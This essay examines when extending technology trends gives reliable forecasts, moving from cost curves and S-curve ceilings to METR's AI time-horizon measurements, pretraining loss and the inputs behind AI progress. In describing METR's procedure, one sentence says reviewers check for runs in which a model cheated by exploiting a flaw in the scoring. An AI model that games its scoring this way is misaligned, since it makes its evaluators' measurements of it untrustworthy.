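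## When does extending a trend give good forecasts?

A single example can support either side of an argument about trends. The iPod's storage stopped doubling after a few years, while the number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling for half a century. A fairer test is to hindcast many technologies, using earlier data to predict later results that are already known, especially if the set includes technologies nobody argues about, such as beer and polystyrene.

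### A test on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies. For one past year after another, they predicted each technology's later costs using only the data up to that year. They measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, so predicting three times the true cost counts as badly as predicting a third of it.

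Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas, including a generalised version of Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two matched past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

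Errors grew steadily as forecasts extended further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used solar power costs from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

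The two laws perform alike because, as Nagy and colleagues found, production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) and total production x grows as e^(gt), where t is time. Then t = (ln x)/g, so cost falls as x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. For example, if cost falls 10 percent a year and production doubles every three years, each doubling cuts the cost by 27 percent.

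The two laws have very different implications for whether progress is inevitable. Under Moore's law, progress depends only on time, and Nagy and colleagues call such progress "inexorable". Under Wright's law, progress depends on how much people make, so it would slow down if they made less. To find out which is right, researchers need technologies whose production suddenly jumped or collapsed, and the database had too few of them. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better, and that both laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. A smooth trend over time is therefore no evidence that progress would continue without the effort that has accompanied it so far.

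### How fast do the errors grow?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecasting errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. Farmer and Lafond's model was more accurate on average, particularly a few years ahead, than that of Nagy and colleagues, who had assumed that costs return to their old trend line.

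A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends the line τ years into the future. There are two sources of error:

- New shocks accumulate. Each adds K² to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so τ years of them add τK².
- The estimated drift is wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies this variance by τ².

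Adding the two gives

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m, which means the forecast reaches about as far forward as the data reach back. Most of the error in shorter forecasts comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove, while most of the error in longer forecasts comes from misestimating the rate.

Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so m is 5 and the variance ten years ahead is K²(10 + 100/5), or 30K². With thirty years of data, m is 29 and the variance is about 13.4K², so the typical error is only a third smaller.

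Real forecasts did worse than this. Their squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year's change. The variance then becomes

K²[(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors. The table applies both formulas to a ten-year forecast. The last column is for a technology with K = 0.10, meaning its cost typically differs from the trend by about 10 percent in one year.

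| Data available | Variance, simple formula | Variance, θ = 0.63 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 30K² | 51K² | Factor of 2.0 |
| 30 years | 13.4K² | 24K² | Factor of 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 10K² | 18K² | Factor of 1.5 |

If the cost of this technology has been falling by about 10 percent a year, the central forecast is that in ten years it will be 37 percent of today's. With six years of data, one standard deviation either way gives a range from 18 to 75 percent. That is a wide range, but it still implies that the cost will probably fall. (The true uncertainty is greater, because someone with five yearly changes can't estimate K well either.)

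Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the number of years ahead, much as the corrected formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond had chosen θ to fit these errors, but it is impressive that one value worked for all twenty forecast lengths. Forecasts made from more data were more accurate, as they should be if rates of progress are fairly stable. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied.

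The study's choice of technologies makes its results look better than a real forecaster could expect. It started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in the study's data. Nobody in the 1960s could have known to leave it out. Experts did no better in that case, since for decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The study is good evidence that technologies which keep improving do so at fairly steady rates, but weaker evidence that a new technology will keep improving.

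Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improves, the more erratic its improvement is. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. They had no firm explanation, but suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as other investments do.

### Why can't forecasters see the ceiling coming?

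None of these formulas includes a ceiling. Fitting an S-curve would add one, but the early data contain almost no information about where the curve will level off.

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and grow by the same rule as in the earlier table of S-curves. One has a ceiling of 1,000, one has a ceiling of 10,000 and one has none. After five years they are 31.5, 31.95 and 32, so a measurement error of 2 percent would hide the difference. After twelve years they are about 983, 3,361 and 4,096.

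Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use the equation for the standard S-curve to explain the problem. In this equation, a quantity y with ceiling L grows at the proportional rate k(1 − y/L). While y is small compared with L, this rate is close to k, so the data give information about k but hardly any about L.

A forecaster can use Farmer and Lafond's results to estimate how much data it would take to detect that growth is slowing. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity grows by 0.40 a year at first. By the time the quantity reaches 5 percent of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen only to 0.38. For costs that improve this fast, the standard deviation of the yearly changes, K, is typically about 0.32. The average of m yearly changes has a standard error of K/√m, so detecting a drop of 0.02 at two standard errors would take (2 × 0.32/0.02)² years of data,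 or about a thousand. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved and ten years of data at that rate would be enough, but the quantity is then only one doubling away from its limit.

Even perfect measurements of early growth may not show where it will level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then begins to slow. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical. Something like this can happen when a new product spreads, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their behaviour may reveal nothing about how many other people will ever want one.

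People who fit S-curves anyway tend to announce the slowdown too early. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have been predicting an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept growing. They were right that oil is finite, but this didn't help them date the peak. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that there would eventually be 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the number of cases was at least ten times higher. In their simulation of an epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point arrived.

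Theodore Modis, whose own forecast of internet adoption was too low, warns about this bias in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field. He writes that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and advises forecasters to prefer the answer with the highest ceiling. He is more hopeful than Sandberg and colleagues about estimating ceilings, and cites a study that used 35,000 fits to simulated data to tabulate the expected errors. But those tables assume that the process follows the standard S-curve, which a forecaster usually doesn't know.

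The same disagreement exists about AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces a plot in which METR's time horizons rise exponentially, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future.

Evidence about a ceiling has to come from outside the trend, such as from the physics of the device or the number of possible customers. Without it, a forecaster has no good reason to predict a plateau soon or to assume there will never be one.

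### Trends that held and trends that broke

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell chip had 208 billion in 2024. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Blackwell is two pieces of silicon joined together, but counting one piece only raises the doubling time to 2.1 years.

Gordon Moore's first forecast shows how much the rate matters. In 1965 he had about six years of data and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for another ten years, reaching 65,000. That was close to right. In 1975 he lowered his predicted rate to one doubling every two years. If he had kept predicting yearly doubling, his forecast for 2024 would have been more than 100 million times too high.

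Solar modules are the other famous success. The price of a watt of capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 works out at 27 cents. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt that year, partly because they had built too many factories. That price is well below the central forecast but within two standard deviations of it.

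The fall in solar prices was interrupted in the 2000s, when prices rose for several years because materials had become more expensive. Industry experts correctly told Nagy and colleagues that the rise would be short-lived, but no one could have told this at the time from a graph of prices alone.

Processor clock speeds had an equally good record until their growth slowed sharply. Intel sold a 100-megahertz Pentium in 1994 and a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, so speeds had doubled about every two years. At that rate, they would have reached almost 4,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

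Clock speeds stalled because of heat. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a given area of chip used about the same power even as it ran faster. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Any further increase in speed would have made the chips too hot. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, so transistor counts kept rising. People had used "Moore's law" for both trends, and a forecaster who treated them as one would have wrongly expected clock speeds to keep rising too.

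Some people foresaw the problem. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that if chips continued on their current path, they would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. He based the warning on heat because the record of clock speeds showed no sign of trouble.

Travel speeds stopped rising for other reasons. The speed record for piloted aircraft rose from 700 miles per hour in 1947 to 4,520 in 1967, when the X-15 rocket plane set a mark that still stands. Passengers could fly at twice the speed of sound on Concorde from 1976 until 2003, but today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Engineers know how to build faster airliners, but drag makes them burn more fuel, and few passengers were willing to pay the extra fare. The United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise.

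A trend can also reverse. The cost of building coal power plants fell for most of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money. On a graph of dollars per unit of capacity, that spending looks like lost progress, even though people benefited from it.

Other trends speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of space launches, found that starting around 2010, the year SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket, each doubling of the total payload sent to orbit came with a larger drop in costs than before. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic.

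### How well did older technology forecasts do?

Most technology forecasts predict events rather than the next point on a graph. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine features of such forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate predictions of when events would happen. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but were less accurate about when. Forecasts were too early as often as they were too late.

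*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a success rate of about 38 percent for one set of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead, and 14 percent for those that looked further. Kott and Perconti's own study had a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 made in the 1990s, some of them in a novel. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists graded each forecast from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

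The two studies defined success differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist somewhere in the world by 2020, at least as a tested system, so a forecast still counted as correct if the technology arrived fifteen years early. They also removed qualifiers such as "if research makes sufficient progress". Neither figure helps much in judging how far to trust a predicted date for advanced AI, but the lower one is more relevant.

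Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had found the same pattern in a list of 100 innovations that two futurists in 1967 expected by 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half of all the forecasts. Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see steady trends in the cost and capability of computers. If so, those forecasts succeeded because they were based on measured trends.

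None of these success rates counts developments that the forecasters failed to predict, a limitation Kott and Perconti acknowledge in their own study. A list of expected weapons can score well even if it leaves out the weapon that mattered most.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) followed up the work of Fye and colleagues by checking 423 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects including energy and population as well as technology. Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion. But this time, forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than forecasts of ten years. The scoring rule may partly explain this, because its 30 percent margin allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine.

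Open Philanthropy had commissioned that study, but its researcher Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from any of these exercises. The forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and the difficulty of their questions is hard to judge. A useful test would compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as extending the previous trend, but the old studies rarely allow this. He was also unconvinced by the "uninformed guesses" that Mullins used for comparison.

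Many old forecasts are also too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to grade. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was close.

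### What will a given level of the measure mean?

The forecast about high-IQ machines was vague because its authors cared about something they had no way to measure. Forecasters of AI often have the same problem, as in the example of perplexity and chess from *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*

The same problem arises outside AI, in solar power. Farmer and Lafond forecast module prices well. In the same paper, they noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Modules became even cheaper than expected, but a solar plant also needs land, wiring, a grid connection and, increasingly, batteries. Experts, in contrast, underestimated solar power. The International Energy Agency's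 optimistic scenario had solar panels producing 16 percent of electricity in 2050, which now looks much too low.

DNA sequencing is a more extreme case. Its cost fell by an average of 57 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, the fastest fall of any technology they studied. Someone could have used that trend to estimate when a hospital could afford to sequence every patient, but not when any disease would be cured, because researchers still had to find out what the sequences meant.

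To predict the consequences of a trend, a forecaster also needs to know how the measure relates to those consequences, and has to test that relationship too. Sometimes the relationship is simple. If a buyer needs only solar modules, halving their price lets the buyer get twice as many for the same money. For a measure of machine ability, the relationship might be between a test score and the share of a job that people hand over to machines. Nobody can test that relationship against the past until there are several years of data on both.

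### When has extrapolation earned trust?

Trend extrapolation has worked best in cases that meet these conditions:

- The quantity has kept the same definition throughout, and the record is at least as long as the forecast. With six years of data, a forecast for next year is reasonable and a forecast for the next twenty is mostly a guess about the rate.
- The forecaster gives a range, and takes its width from the errors that the same method made on past data. Those data should include technologies that disappointed people.
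- Whatever has been pushing the trend can keep growing. For most technologies that includes production and spending, so a forecaster has to ask who will pay for the next few doublings and why.
- Someone has looked for limits outside the series itself, as Gelsinger did with heat. Laws and customers can be limits too.
- The question is about the measured quantity, or about something with a known relationship to it.

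Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast of 2013 came close to meeting these conditions. They used 33 years of data to look 17 years ahead and based their range partly on past forecasting errors, but those errors came only from technologies that had improved. Someone forecasting clock speeds in 2004 could have been just as careful with the data and still been badly wrong, because the heat problem was not visible in past speeds.

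## How steady are today's AI trends, and what could break them?

METR's time horizon is the best-known data series on AI progress, and it meets some of the conditions for a trustworthy forecast. Its definition has barely changed, and it covers models released since 2019. But seven years is a short record, and AI systems keep becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

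METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has four steps.

1. METR hires people to attempt each task and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
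2. METR connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. A program scores most of the results automatically. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

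The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half. Other levels of reliability come from the same curve. Suppose h is 40 hours and b is 1. The model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 10 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

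A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating short tasks doesn't lengthen a model's horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

A 50 percent success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model may be reliable on some of them and consistently fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks were in which group could get a lot of dependable work out of such a model, but without that knowledge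 would have to check everything.

### From minutes to a working week

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, the same as before. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

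With the old tasks, those last two figures were 165 and 109 days. The models were mostly the same, but the new tasks made the early ones look weaker and some of the later ones stronger. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. So the measured rate of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes, as METR acknowledges.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

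Any forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the horizon to grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from a working week to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10 times | 1.7 years |
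| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 1.4 years |

The dates run from early 2028 to the end of 2029, a narrow range for a fiftyfold increase, but every row depends on growth staying exponential.

The starting point for extrapolation is also uncertain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were expected to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those; the other lengths were estimates. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so its estimated horizon depends on a handful of tasks whose lengths nobody has measured. Even Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes had a 95 percent confidence interval from under three hours to about twelve.

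METR's longer tasks were meant to help with this. But timing people gets harder as tasks get longer, because each attempt at a week-long task takes a week of an expert's time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves are more sensitive. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people who failed would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts a predicted date by only about four months. The trend could still be distorted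 if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Human completion time may also be an uneven scale for measuring how hard tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. On the revised scale, tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

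This could explain some of the rapid growth after 2023, since GPT-4 started at under four minutes, but it can't explain the growth since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, or one doubling every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence, but the pace is consistent with METR's latest figure.

### What the tasks leave out

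METR's tasks are better defined than most work. They come with full instructions and a clear criterion of success, and they don't require dealing with a difficult client or remembering what colleagues decided last month. The human completion times also come from people who were new to the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who may need far longer than an employee who knows the code. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

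METR's original study found that models do worse as work gets messier. METR later found that their performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result, not just whether it passes automatic tests. In March 2026 its researchers asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed such tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

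The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the gap to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

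The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

METR agrees with most of these criticisms and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, but it defends the trend. It has found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the horizons themselves differ widely. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have also grown similarly, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

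This reply is reasonable but limited. If messy work is harder for AI by a constant factor, models will improve at it at the same pace but reach any given level later. Someone who thinks judgement needs a different kind of training has no reason to expect that, and there is not yet a long enough series of measurements on judgement to settle the question.

### A series that broke upwards

A language model begins its training by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

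loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that always assigned the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI usually keeps such numbers secret. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should share this measure and use it in common safety standards. According to overfeed.news' summary of the data, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If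 the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right piece of code rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent.

Most of the improvement in pretraining loss came at the end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, with a bend in February 2026. The rate at which loss fell rose about sevenfold at the bend, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year.

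Anyone who had extended the line at the end of 2025 would have predicted far too little progress, whereas the forecasters of clock speeds predicted too much. Many people outside the AI laboratories had concluded that pretraining was plateauing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that it wasn't.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A model at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate, or in about three years at the old rate.

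It is unclear which rate a forecaster should use, because there are few models after the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide up text, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

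The bend may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, the gains from two years of research and new chips arrived at once. This explanation has some support, since loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, only twice the rate before the bend. If gw is right, the curve will soon flatten again.

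Anthropic's data also make OpenAI look like a special case. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had not stalled beforehand.

Broader measures of ability show no sudden change in early 2026. Kaplan observes that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Reinforcement learning greatly raised test scores but hardly changed loss. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, so scores can rise while loss stays the same. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds that among open models (those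 anyone can download) with the same loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall.

Those broader measures had also accelerated two years earlier. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that models trained to reason step by step appeared. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined accelerated. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not concentrated on.

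So in three years, AI has accelerated at least twice in ways that extrapolation would have missed, and the accelerations appeared in different measures. No one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss either, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

### How long can the inputs keep growing?

All these measures have risen while developers have put more resources into each model. The computing used to train the largest models (training compute) has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year, doubling every five or six months. Chips improve much more slowly, so developers have made up the difference by buying more of them, running them for longer and using less precise arithmetic.

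*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a run would have to spend about $14 billion three years later to keep pace.

Sevilla and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined what would stop this growth first. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and it is the level the trend would reach by then if compute grew fourfold a year. The tightest limits they found were electricity and chip supply.

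**Chips.** Packaging processors and making enough fast memory for them are bigger obstacles than making the processors themselves. Sevilla and colleagues expected manufacturers to produce enough by 2030 for a single training run to use the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip. But their estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million, and factories take years to build.

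**Electricity.** Companies planned their first one-gigawatt AI campuses for 2026. If the largest campus doubled in size every year, it would need 16 gigawatts by 2030. Running all year, it would use 140 terawatt-hours, about a third of what all the world's data centres used in 2024. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put that total at about 415 terawatt-hours and projected about 945 for 2030. Sevilla and colleagues thought a single site could get 1 to 5 gigawatts by then, and that larger training runs would have to be spread over several sites.

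**Data.** *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, a token being a word or part of one. It projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and OpenAI's loss has fallen faster than ever. Developers can reuse text, have models write new text, and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. A shortage of text could still slow pretraining, but the 2026 data show no sign of this.

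Money looked like the weakest input at the end of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Investors worried about how companies were financing AI and whether it would pay. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and on December 4 the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 level.

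Existing chips keep running when share prices fall, and companies with large profits can keep building. Debt is more worrying. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It added that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

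If lenders pulled back, the trend would probably slow rather than stop. People often think of ability in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only as fast as chips improve, say by a factor of 1.4 a year, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold, which is 53 percent of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon followed effective compute, it would double about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, instead of every 3.6 months. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need compute to discover more efficient methods.

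A credit squeeze in 2026 would mostly hold back models trained in 2028 and after, because companies have already paid for much of what they are now building.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI might raise efficiency fast enough to make up for slower growth in everything else. Until recently there was little evidence about this beyond the companies' own claims. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating the question, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

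METR's main evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

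Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table describing what was missing. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it all.

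The published part leaves considerable doubt. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. The tests mostly have clear right answers, like the tasks behind the time horizon.

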